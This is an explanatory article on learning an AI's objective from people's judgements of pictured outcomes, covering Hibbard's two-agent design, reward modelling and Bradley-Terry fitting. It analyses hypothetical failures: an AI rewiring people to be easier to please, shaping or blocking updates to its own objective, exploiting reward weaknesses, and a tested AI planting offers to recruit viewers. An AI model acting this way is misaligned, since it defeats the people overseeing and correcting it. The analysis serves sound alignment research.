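# Specifying an AI's Values by Having People Judge Visualised Outcomes

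## What does it mean to specify an AI's values by showing people outcomes?

Value specification is the problem of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system an objective that captures what people want. In one approach, people judge images, video clips or simulated worlds that show what the system might bring about. A learning program then turns their judgements into the system's objective, so nobody has to write the objective as a rule.

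A city might ask an AI system to redesign its town square. The system shows residents two versions of the finished square and asks which they prefer. After enough answers, it can predict which of two designs a resident would pick, and it then searches for the design it predicts residents will like most. *The urban right to AI* (2026), Mushkani's doctoral thesis on public space, describes a similar project in Montréal. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped to build a dataset of 37,710 comparisons between pictures of public spaces. Mushkani used it to tune an image generator towards local preferences, but no AI system went on to rebuild a real space.

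The idea has no settled name, its literature is scattered, and the terms used for it don't specify that people judge outcomes visually. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives the fullest statement of it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), under the heading of learning human values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "reward modeling", which covers learning an objective from a user's feedback whether or not the user looks at a picture. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, calls acquiring people's preferences about outcomes *Utility Extraction*.

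### Why not write the rule down?

A computer's goal has to be specified exactly, and it is easy to specify it wrongly. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers define safe driving as always giving way. The car may never make its turn at a busy junction. Goals for household chores are hard to specify at all. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) imagine training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula that judges from the robot's sensor readings whether the table is clean.

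Spending more time writing down one's values would not obviously help. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) considers someone buying an ordinary product, who cares about price, safety, beauty, reliability and more criteria the longer she thinks about it. Suppose she stops at 24. She must still score every option on each one, decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and allow for the possibility that the criteria do not simply add up. According to Heylighen, most values are also implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being aware of it. King Midas, for example, left food and family out of his wish because he did not think of them.

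Heylighen goes further and argues that nobody can specify a mathematically complete measure of value for open-ended situations, because the interacting variables produce more possible outcomes than any computer could evaluate. If this is right, the problem applies to learned measures as much as to handwritten ones. But the proposals that use pictures need only a measure that does well at ranking the outcomes the system will actually choose among.

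Hibbard also distrusts written rules, for a reason drawn from psychology. He cites experiments, described in a 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, in which men said which of two photographs of women's faces they preferred. The researchers laid the photographs face down and then handed over the preferred one, but sometimes they secretly swapped it for the other. Many of the men given the wrong photograph readily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard infers that people cannot accurately state their own values. In machine translation, programs that learned from large samples of real usage did better than programs built on expert linguists' rules, and he expects statistical learning to do better with values too.

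The photograph experiment is awkward evidence for this purpose. Hibbard uses it to show that people invent reasons, and it does show that. But the men who defended the wrong photograph apparently hadn't noticed the swap, so their original preference cannot have been very strong.

People can often recognise a good result that they could not describe or produce, and the approach depends on this. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the correct behaviour. They admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it. Some of the best evidence for the assumption comes from Christiano and colleagues, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although they saw no clear way to write a formula that would reward one. A backflip is easy to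 judge because nearly everything that makes it good or bad is visible on the screen within a couple of seconds. It is much harder to show in a picture whether a town square floods in spring, or who feels welcome there after dark.

One objection to moving from rules to data is that "learn it from people" is itself a specification, and a hard one. A commenter raises it under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a full account of what humans care about from their behaviour. The commenter argues that somebody has to define what counts as the human, decide what to do when people contradict themselves, and pick among the many goals that fit the same behaviour. The post's author agrees. Asking people to judge pictures eases the last difficulty, because a choice between two squares is easier to interpret than a year of someone's walking habits, but it does little for the others.

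### Outcomes, utilities and proxies

An outcome is a state of the world, or a stretch of its history, that the system's actions could bring about, such as the rebuilt square on opening day or its first ten years. A visualisation is the image, video or explorable simulation that shows an outcome to the person judging it. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a robot's movements over ten seconds. Engineers write it as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where each s is a state and each a is the action the system takes in the state before it.

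People supply preferences, which must be turned into numbers for the machine to use. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) distinguishes preferences, which express what someone favours among the available alternatives, from utility functions, which represent those preferences numerically. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Hibbard notes that one can write such a function for any preferences that are complete (the person can rank any two outcomes, ties included) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Real people's preferences don't always meet these conditions. A reward function also assigns numbers, but it scores each step of a trajectory, and the system tries to collect a high total.

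Two kinds of learned model come up often. A reward model predicts the score people would give an outcome or a piece of behaviour. A world model predicts what will happen after given actions, sometimes as video. In the town square example, the world model predicts what will happen to the square, and the reward model predicts how residents will rate the result.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about, such as how good a picture looks. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for. Heylighen gives the example of teaching to the test. In machine learning, Leike and colleagues note that directly optimising the standard scores for machine translation and generated images yields degenerate results.

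### Five steps, and what each takes for granted

The proposals differ a good deal in their machinery, but most follow roughly the same procedure.

1. Generate candidate outcomes: the system draws up several designs for the square.
2. Render them: a program turns each design into something a resident can look at.
3. Collect judgements: residents choose, rank or score what they see.
4. Fit an objective: a learning algorithm finds a function that reproduces the judgements and extends them to designs nobody has seen.
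5. Let the system pursue that objective.

The steps can overlap. Christiano and colleagues run theirs simultaneously, so people compare new behaviour while the reward model is still learning from their earlier answers.

Generating candidate outcomes assumes that people's judgements of them will reveal what those people care about. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train run on towards some people or divert it towards others. A system might have met only easy cases, where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to divert harm onto a bystander give the same answers in all of these cases. Their answers differ only in the rare case where there are people on both tracks and more of them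 on the current one. Likewise, if every sketch of the square includes a playground, no number of answers will reveal how much residents want one.

A rendering has to show what matters and show it accurately. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) criticises researchers for often treating the interface as an implementation detail, despite evidence that it affects the quality of people's feedback. Sometimes people can judge the raw output directly, as when they compare two clips side by side. When the output is too low-level or complex to judge, another program has to transform it first, and that program affects what people notice.

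The procedure treats people's answers as a sign of what they want, at least on average. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison. They could call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and the researchers left declined pairs out of the data. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. This sensibly allows for slips of attention, but not for an error that everybody makes in the same direction, such as preferring whichever square the artist drew in sunshine.

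Fitting an objective to people's judgements assumes that the judgements fit on a single scale and that the scale carries over to new cases. Leike and colleagues are fairly hopeful about learning what users intend, noting that machine learning has succeeded with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when it had enough labelled examples. The 2024 paper *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes the single scale. It objects that numerical utilities neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for trading one against the other. Mushkani's results give this objection some support. When residents compared pictures from the tuned and original generators, 700 judgements favoured the tuned version, 300 favoured the original, and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani takes the large number of neutral judgements as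 a reason for public deliberation and warns against forcing them into an optimisation, though a neutral answer can also mean that the two pictures looked much alike.

Letting the system pursue the objective assumes that a high score still means a good outcome once the system is searching hard for high scores. Goodhart's law gives a general reason to doubt this. One precaution is to keep collecting feedback throughout training, which Christiano and colleagues found stopped their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Reddy and colleagues look for the behaviour that the reward model rates highest and show it to the user, hoping to catch a mistaken high score before the system acts on it. Both methods work only if the person can see the fault in what they are shown.

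### What people see

Christiano and colleagues showed people one- to two-second clips of what their system had already done in a video game or physics simulator. Because the clips show events that really took place there, no forecast can mislead the viewer. But the system has to act before anyone can object, which is harmless in a video game but would be a bad way to rebuild a public square.

People can judge an AI's predicted behaviour before the AI acts. Reddy and colleagues train a world model on data from earlier exploration and use it to generate trajectories that never happened. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and so can reject a car crash before one happens. The method depends on how well the world model predicts.

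Judging a still image of a possible place or society is different, because the viewer must imagine the life that goes on there. The residents' two versions of the town square are images of this kind, as are the Montréal pictures. *LIVS* (2025), which presents the Montréal dataset, suggests using the tuned generator in public consultations, where pictures may be easier to discuss than technical planning diagrams. In a Los Angeles project, *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects* (2024), researchers worked with a landscape architecture firm to see whether image generators could help designers and the people who would use a park understand each other. An image generator may have no world model, so it can draw thriving trees on a square where trees would die.

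Hibbard's design goes furthest by letting the viewer explore a detailed visual simulation, with sound, of a short interval at the end of a possible future. The viewer then gives it a value between 0 and 1. Hibbard sets this out in equations, as part of a design for an AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

These four kinds of visualisation differ in how far anyone can check them. An engineer can compare a clip with the log of what the robot did, and a ten-second forecast with what happens in the next ten seconds. But nobody can yet compare a picture of a society decades away with what actually happens.

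### Who does the judging

In Montréal, real residents judged the outcomes. Hibbard instead uses a "model human", a simulated person inside the AI's own world model, partly because the system has to evaluate far more possible futures than a real person would ever consider. But the objective can then be no better than the simulation of the people whose values it should capture.

Ordinary experiments also use simulated judges, but these are much simpler than Hibbard's. Reddy and colleagues tested their method with simulated users, and Christiano and colleagues ran comparisons in which a program answered in place of a person, always choosing the clip with the higher true score. Using such a program, which already has the right answer, fairly tests whether an algorithm can recover a known objective from feedback, but it gives no evidence about how people judge pictures.

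Even with a perfect simulation of a person, researchers would have to decide which version of the person to ask. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes, for the sake of argument, that they could place someone in a simulation of any complexity, give them false memories of their past, and observe what they do. A commenter objects that someone with different experiences would become a different person with different values, so the observations wouldn't yield a single consistent utility function. The post's author replies that one could start with the person as they are today and add only new experiences, but concedes that if the objection holds in general, every attempt to find a person's true utility function will fail. Hibbard's design uses no fake memories. Its model humans judge the future by the values they have at a fixed date.

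## How could people explore and score a simulated future?

Hibbard fixed the date of his model humans' values to repair his own earlier proposal. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) suggested that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into far more intelligent machines as a basic motive, rewarding them for human happiness and punishing them for unhappiness. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, or measures such as health and wealth, and use the predictions as values. The AI would infer its score from people's expressions and behaviour, without anyone deliberately scoring an outcome.

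### The trouble with rewarding smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, asked whether a superintelligence with this motive would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to reason. Hibbard wrote that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, and that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference.

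Yudkowsky replied that the training examples do not determine which difference matters. If they contain smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts only human smiles fits them all, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smiles. Since the examples include no molecular smiles, they give the AI no reason to prefer the first rule. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, because an AI could know that molecular smiles aren't people and still have a motive to make them.

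He also argued that perfectly understanding human smiles would not help, since a powerful enough AI could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. While the AI was weak, it would get smiles by pleasing people, and nobody would notice a problem. *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* makes the same point about training an AI on camera views of smiling humans: a powerful search will probably find solutions that would never occur to a growing child, so harmless early behaviour is a poor guide to later safety.

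Hibbard eventually reached a similar conclusion. By 2008 he had replaced visible happiness with people's "long-term life satisfaction", a better goal than a smile. But Hibbard (2012) conceded in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that an AI with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. After that, he regarded the argument about smiley faces as moot and the 2001 idea as superseded by a new design.

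### One agent learns and another acts

The new design first appeared in Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which won a prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, says people have largely forgotten it. His later book gives the full version.

An AI needs great learning ability to work out what people value, but it is dangerous to let such an AI act before it knows what they value. Hibbard's design therefore uses two agents. The first only watches and learns a model of the world and the people in it, and the second uses that model to choose actions.

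The first agent looks for the computer program that best explains everything it has observed:

λ(h_m) = argmax_q P(h_m | q) φ(q)

Here h_m is the history of observations and actions up to the end of the learning period, and q is a candidate program. P(h_m | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in that history, and φ(q) is a weight that favours short programs. The chosen program, q_m, becomes the world model. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It would produce the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The weight falls by a factor of four for each extra bit of program, so a longer program is chosen only if it makes the observed history much more probable.

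A model learned only by watching would contain little information about how the world responds to an AI's actions. Hibbard addresses this by using many surrogate agents, each of which talks to one person and shows that person things. The first agent also watches these conversations. The surrogates never communicate with one another, so none of them can build a picture of society as a whole.

Hibbard offers a proof that the first agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The agent is scored only on how well its model explains a history that has already ended, so no report it makes can improve its score. The argument is sound, but it covers only the first agent. In the companion paper, Hibbard describes the surrogates as safe, human-level AI agents, so the design assumes that somebody has already made human-level AI safe, at least for private conversation.

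### Asking people in the future how they feel

Nobody knows how to find a person's values by inspecting the inner workings of such a model, so the second agent simply talks to the simulated people inside it. In Hibbard's first attempt, the agent tries out a course of action in the model, runs the model forward to a future date and asks a simulated person there to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The model contains chance events, so the same question can get different answers. Equation 7.7 averages them:

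u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

In this equation, d is a person, z′ is one possible history of the simulated world up to the future date, and h_d(z′) is what d has lived through in that history. Each z″ is a way the conversation could continue until d answers, w(z″) is the answer, and P(z″ | z′) is the probability of that continuation. Suppose d answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.5 with probability 0.3, and otherwise fails to answer in time. The numerator is then 0.63 and the denominator is 0.9, so d's value for this future is 0.7.

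Equation 7.8 then averages over everybody:

u_q(h′, z′) = Σ u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) / |D|

D is the set of people alive when the second agent starts work, |D| is the number of people in that set, and h′ is the agent's own record of actions and observations up to the future date. Parents or guardians answer on behalf of young children.

These two equations reward the AI for changing people's values. The term u_d(z′) represents d's values in the future z′, and the AI's actions help determine those values. For example, residents might rate their old town square 0.5 and a good new one 0.7, but brain surgery could make them rate any square 1. An AI that maximises equation 7.8 would choose the surgery. This repeats the mistake of 2001, except that the measure is people's answers to a question instead of their smiles.

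### Letting today's people tour the future

Hibbard's fix is to judge d's future life by d's present values. In symbols, u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) becomes u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′)), where z_m is a history of the simulated world that stops at the present. Today's residents might score a future full of surgically contented neighbours at 0.05. The AI cannot change how the simulated residents of today respond, whatever it later does to the residents.

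The design needs pictures because of this repair. A person in the future can rate what they have just lived through, but today's person hasn't lived through it, so the agent has to show it to them. It runs two copies of the world model, one stopped at the judge's date and the other at the future date, and connects them. The agent asks the simulated person in the first copy to value the world in the second. It uses that person's responses to choose a view of the future world, which it sends back as video and sound. This repeats until the person gives a numerical score. The agent supplies the rendering software itself, so a false rendering would produce a false score.

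The remaining equations turn these tours into an objective.

- **7.9:** u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z_x) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z_x). This is the average from 7.7 with a different judge. Here z_x is a history of the simulated world up to the judge's date, and each z″ is now a way that the tour could go and end in a score.
- **7.10:** u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z_x | h_x, q_m) u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)). The agent cannot observe everything about the world at the judge's date, so it averages over the hidden states that fit its record, h_x.
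- **7.11:** u_q(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) / |D|. This is the average over people.
- **7.12:** u_human_values(h_m, h_x, h′) = Σ P(z′ | h′, q_m) u_q(h′, z′, h_x). The agent's record of a future leaves much about it uncertain as well, so it averages over the possible versions of that future.
- **7.13:** This is 7.12 with h_m in the place of h_x, which sets the judges' date to the present.

The function in 7.12 has three arguments because it involves three histories. The agent learns its model from h_m, takes its judges from the end of h_x, and has them judge the future in h′. Equation 7.13 takes the judges from h_m, which is already over, whereas Equation 7.8 in effect took them from h′, where the AI could influence them.

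Hibbard's change removes only one incentive. The AI may still alter people if today's people like what they see of the result, as they might with better schooling, and it may still pick futures that merely look good on the tour. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) addresses a related problem, in which an agent tampers with its own reward sensor. The paper's agent learns a utility function from the reward signal, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with that signal. Hibbard instead changes whose opinion counts, without constraining the agent's actions.

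### Adding up different people's scores

Equation 7.11 adds together different people's scores, although one person's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's. Hibbard admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding them, but argues that everyone has the same maximum and minimum score, which he compares to "one person, one vote". He also expects averaging over many people to smooth out the inconsistencies in each person's answers.

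Giving everyone the same scoring range does not give them equal influence, though. Hibbard points out that someone who gives every future the same score has no effect on the choice. By the same logic, a cautious person whose scores run from 0.4 to 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale.

Averaging the scores can also favour a future in which some people do badly. Suppose three people score future A at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all score future B at 0.6. The mean is 0.633 for A and 0.6 for B, so the AI pursues A and leaves the third person miserable.

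Hibbard considers an alternative from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. Equation 7.14 replaces the average with the lowest score:

u_q(h′, z′, h_x) = min over d of u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))

This rule prefers B, by 0.6 to 0.1. Hibbard rejects it partly because he thinks it is politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies do not help only their worst-off members. The rule also fails if one person gives every future 0, because all futures then tie at 0 and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them.

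Equation 7.15 is his compromise:

u_q(h′, z′, h_x) = Σ f(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))) / |D|

The function f turns a score between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1. It always rises with the score, but more slowly at higher scores, so the AI gains more by lifting a low score than by lifting a high one by the same amount. Hibbard likens this to progressive taxation and leaves the exact function open. The function f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 fits his conditions, and turns 0.9 into 0.945, 0.6 into 0.72 and 0.1 into 0.145.

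| Rule | Future A | Future B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (7.11) | 0.633 | 0.600 | A |
| Minimum (7.14) | 0.100 | 0.600 | B |
| Concave average (7.15) | 0.678 | 0.720 | B |

The compromise does not always lead to the same choice as the minimum rule. If everybody scored B at 0.5, its value under 7.15 would fall to 0.625 and the AI would choose A, whereas under the minimum rule it would still choose B. A different f would change the point at which the choice flips. Collecting more judgements about individual futures won't settle how much the better-off should give up for the worst-off, so somebody has to decide.

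### When the judges change

Under Equation 7.13, people alive today have the final say over the lives of every later generation. Hibbard firmly opposes this. He asks whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries, and he regards an AI that keeps serving outdated values as a bigger risk than one whose objective changes. So the second agent must periodically learn a new model, perhaps at every time step, and collect new scores from the people alive at that point. One way to update the set D is to let its current members decide by consensus who else counts as human, which could admit new kinds of beings who deserve a say.

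Some of the original judges will have died by the time the agent updates its objective. Hibbard warned in 2001 that a machine that maximises average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, and the design has to avoid rewarding this. If it dropped the dead from the calculation, the death of the third person in future A would raise the mean score from 0.633 to 0.9. Hibbard instead counts a dead person's score as 0, so the death lowers the mean to 0.6. This gives the agent a reason to keep the third person alive, but a small one, since the mean falls by only 0.033. The third person's protection would come mainly from the other judges' dislike of a future in which the AI lets people die.

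Updating the judges also brings back the original problem. An AI that expects to serve next year's values can gain by shaping them this year. If it cares only about this year's values, it has a reason to block the update, which would make it work towards something else.

Hibbard tries to avoid both motives with an agent he calls self-modelling. It learns from its own record how much value its past actions led to, as measured by an objective that kept changing, and so it learns to treat the changes as part of its task. It also filters out actions that made people easier to please. For each past action i, it values the events that followed twice, once with the values people held just before the action and once with the values they held at a later time n. Each valuation is a total over the events up to the present, with later events counting for less. The difference δ is the second total minus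 the first, so a positive δ means that people at time n rate the same events more highly. Under the strictest of Hibbard's three conditions, an action is given no value if δ is positive at any later time. The two looser conditions use the average of δ and whether δ trends upwards.

The filter measures how far people's scores moved, but not why. Suppose an AI opens music schools, and ten years later people rate the same concerts at 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the AI had drugged the water supply instead, it could have raised their scores by the same amount, and the strictest condition would reject both actions. This is awkward for Hibbard, who expects education and reducing poverty to change human values a good deal and wants AI to do both. He does not claim to have proved that the agent will act as its designers intended. After listing eight parts of the proposal, he says that anything so complex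 probably contains errors.

### Could the model know people well enough?

This approach depends on an AI predicting what a person would say after touring a world nobody has seen. Hibbard compares this to long-married couples learning to finish each other's sentences, and says an AI above human level could learn to do the same for everyone it watches for long enough. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* also argues that human values are part of the world, so an accurate model of the world includes them. Hibbard worries less about an AI that fails to learn people's values than about one that learns the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly and dominates everyone else on their behalf.

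The marriage comparison is weaker than it sounds, because spouses predict each other's reactions to familiar things and find out almost at once when they are wrong. Nobody has any feedback on how people react to a tour of the world in 2300, so a model could predict everyday conversation very well and still be wrong about their reactions to the tour. Hibbard would let designers hold back the second agent until the estimated errors fall below a set threshold, but they would have to base those estimates on observed behaviour. A better check would be to show the real people a sample of the same tours and compare their scores with the model's, although this would test the model only on that sample.

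Learning so much about people also takes a great deal of surveillance. Hibbard calls the design extremely intrusive and suggests two ways of opting out. A person could refuse to talk to a surrogate agent but let the first agent keep observing and modelling them. Their values would still count, though perhaps less accurately. Or they could refuse the modelling too, but then they would have no direct influence on the AI, and their only protection would be the compassion of the people who did have influence.

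### Putting real people in front of the screen

In Hibbard's companion paper, real people explore the simulated future, but they do so to test a proposed AI, and their reactions do not become its objective. The system learns a model of the world and lets the AI under test act inside it. When the simulation has finished, the designers explore the resulting world. They can pan and zoom as in Google Earth, and run time forwards and backwards as in Vis5D, a program Hibbard co-wrote for exploring weather simulations. Because chance affects each run, they can view several futures side by side. The system can also calculate statistics about people's health, wealth and intelligence in each one.

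Hibbard's simulations show the world that the AI, based on its own model, would try to bring about. He doesn't expect them to predict the future accurately. Using pictures to check an objective is more modest than using them for scoring, and in some ways more convincing. A designer who sees that the simulated residents have all had brain surgery can reject the objective without giving the scene a number between 0 and 1.

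The AI under test might work out that people will be watching. It could then write into the simulated world an offer to work for any viewer who helps it. To guard against this, Hibbard gives the AI an objective that concerns only the simulated world and places no value on anything after the simulation ends, and he lets nobody look until the simulation is complete. A viewer who reads the offer is therefore too late to do anything the AI would value. Hibbard does not claim that this completely resolves the issue, and he thinks the greater danger is that users will be tempted to modify the system to act for them in the real world.

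### Do the simulated people matter?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a different worry, that a simulated person detailed enough to predict a real one may also be conscious, and that an AI could create and delete such people in enormous numbers. Hibbard's design would use a great many simulated people, because it repeatedly simulates everyone in D as a judge for each future under consideration. It also simulates the people who live in those futures, including the terrible futures that the judges are meant to reject.

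Hibbard says the simulated environment in his testing system contains no humans, only a simulation model of them. That doesn't show that the model feels nothing. His statement also fits badly with his 2001 column, where he argued that physical brains explain minds, predicted conscious machines and said people must take responsibility for those machines' happiness. Given those views, it is hard to see why an accurate enough simulation of a person could not suffer.

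Hibbard accepts that no computer in this universe could calculate his equations exactly, and he suggests breaking the world model into parts, such as one that covers only the AI's dialogue with a single person. A model that predicts someone's answers without reproducing the rest of their mental life might be less likely to have experiences, but it might also be worse at predicting how they would react to something wholly new, which the design needs it to do.

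### A library of worlds

In 2025 a pseudonymous author, "ank", posted a much looser proposal to an online forum. It also has people explore worlds before choosing them, but it doesn't use a utility function. The AI would be a static place instead of an agent. Visitors could walk through its store of simulated pasts and futures, but at first they couldn't use it to change anything outside. Long stretches of time would look hazy, like a long-exposure photograph, and would sharpen when a visitor focused on one moment. People would make the decisions themselves, by direct democracy. For AI systems that do act in the world, every citizen would have a "change button", and if perhaps half the voters pressed it, they could switch the AI off or reprogram it.

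The author claims that static things are provably safe because they have no goals. That may be true of a finished archive, but a very capable system has to predict all those worlds before anyone can visit them. Hibbard's watching agent, with its surrogates and proof, is an attempt to make that prediction step safe. The few replies to the post were polite. One commenter grouped it with work by informal outsiders who might hold a piece of the answer, and another advised the author to start from how people are actually building advanced AI.

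## How do judgements of images and clips become a goal for the system?

Hibbard's judges score every future between 0 and 1. Engineers who work with real people more often show them two pictures or clips and ask which is better. A program then works out scores that would explain the answers.

### What one answer tells the system

Suppose a city has four designs, A, B, C and D, for its square. Residents could score them, label them, choose between two of them or put all four in order. The last column below gives the most information the system can get from one answer, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

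| Form of feedback | Example | What the system learns | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | A gets 7 | How good A is on this resident's own scale | 3.3 |
| Label (good, neutral or unsafe) | C is unsafe | Which of three groups C belongs to | 1.6 |
| Choice between two | A over B | Which is better, but not by how much | 1.0 |
| Ranking of four | A, B, C, D | The order of all six pairs | 4.6 |

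A score can carry more information than a choice, but residents, like Hibbard's judges, may use the scale differently, so that one gives a 7 where another would give a 5. Scoring also takes longer than comparing, though how much longer depends on the task. When five people judged paintings in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), scoring took 27.28 seconds per item and comparing took 10.71. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found comparisons only slightly faster among eight participants, who had about twice as much text to read when they compared captions.

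Consistency is a better argument for comparisons than speed. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Speed alone is a weak argument because a ten-point score can carry over three times as much information as a choice between two clips. They also tested both forms with a program that always answered correctly. On simulated robots, the reward model learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither form was consistently better.

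A ranking produces many comparisons. Shi gives the example of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but they overlap, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. The whole ranking therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information. InstructGPT's developers trained on all the pairs from a prompt together, which reduced overfitting. A model overfits when it learns its particular examples instead of the general pattern.

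Researchers can also turn scores into comparisons. For *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of how well video generators predict what happens next, fifteen trained annotators rated videos from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and looks. The researchers weighted these ratings 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, ranked the videos by their totals and derived about 6,000 pairs. Under these weights, a video with ratings of 5, 2 and 3 beats one with ratings of 1, 5 and 5, by 3.5 to 3.4, but it would lose under equal weights. The preference that a system learns from such pairs therefore depends partly on the weights the researchers chose.

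People could also demonstrate good behaviour, correct bad behaviour or describe which situations are good. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments. Descriptions, which attach a value to a whole cluster of similar situations, generally did best. But a program with access to the true rewards generated all the feedback, and it is far from obvious that people could write equally accurate descriptions.

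### From choices to numbers

The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each clip a positive strength, s, and suppose that the chance of someone choosing a clip is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(1 over 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

A clip with three times its rival's strength wins three times in four. Strengths must be positive, but a neural network can output any number, so engineers write each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward that the network predicts for the clip:

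P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Only the difference between the rewards matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Adding 100 to every reward wouldn't change any predictions, so a high reward means only that a clip beats the others, not that it's good. For example, a resident who picks A over B might still prefer to keep the old square.

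Suppose the network predicts a reward of 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) = 0.731. If one answer in ten is random, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

Training compares these predictions with real answers. The loss, which measures how badly the model did, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Leaving random answers aside, the loss is 0.313 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.313 if they pick clip 2. Training then moves the two rewards by equal amounts in opposite directions, in proportion to the probability of the answer that the person did not give:

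- If the person picks clip 1, that probability is 0.269. With a step size of 0.5, the rewards move from 2 and 1 to 2.13 and 0.87, and the predicted chance of choosing clip 1 rises to 0.781.
- If the person picks clip 2, it is 0.731. The rewards move to 1.63 and 1.37, and the chance falls to 0.567.

A surprising answer changes the model more than an expected one. Allowing for random answers limits the effect of people's mistakes. If one answer in ten is assumed to be random, the predicted chance of either answer never falls below 0.05, so no single answer can produce a loss above about 3.

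In practice, training adjusts the network's internal weights rather than two separate numbers, so it also changes the rewards of similar clips that nobody has judged. For a video, r is the sum of the rewards for each step in the clip. People judge the whole clip, and the network learns from many such judgements which steps to reward.

The fitted rewards measure how reliably people choose one thing over another, not how much they care, and this is a more serious limitation than random error. Suppose one resident in ten needs a ramp and always picks the design that has one, while the other nine don't notice it and choose at random. The design with the ramp wins 55% of the time, which gives it a lead of ln(55/45) = 0.2 in fitted reward. If 95% of residents mildly prefer benches with backs, those benches get a lead of ln(95/5) = 2.9. A system that maximises the fitted reward would give up the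 ramp to get the benches. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimates of the two percentages more precise.

How neutral answers are counted also affects the result. In the Montréal comparison of the tuned and original image generators, the formula gives the tuned one a lead of 0.85 if the 1,100 neutral answers are left out. The lead falls to 0.39 if each neutral answer counts as half a vote for each side, which is how Christiano and colleagues treated ties.

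### Acting on the fitted rewards

A system can pursue the fitted rewards by reinforcement learning or by planning. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, the reward model scores each step, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more likely in future. This can take millions of steps. A planner instead uses a world model to predict the outcomes of several possible courses of action, adds up the predicted rewards for each, and carries out the one with the highest total. It usually plans again after a few steps, because its predictions are less accurate further ahead.

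Planning needs a good world model and a lot of computation at every decision. But a planner can use new human judgements as soon as the reward model has learned from them, whereas a reinforcement learner needs further training first.

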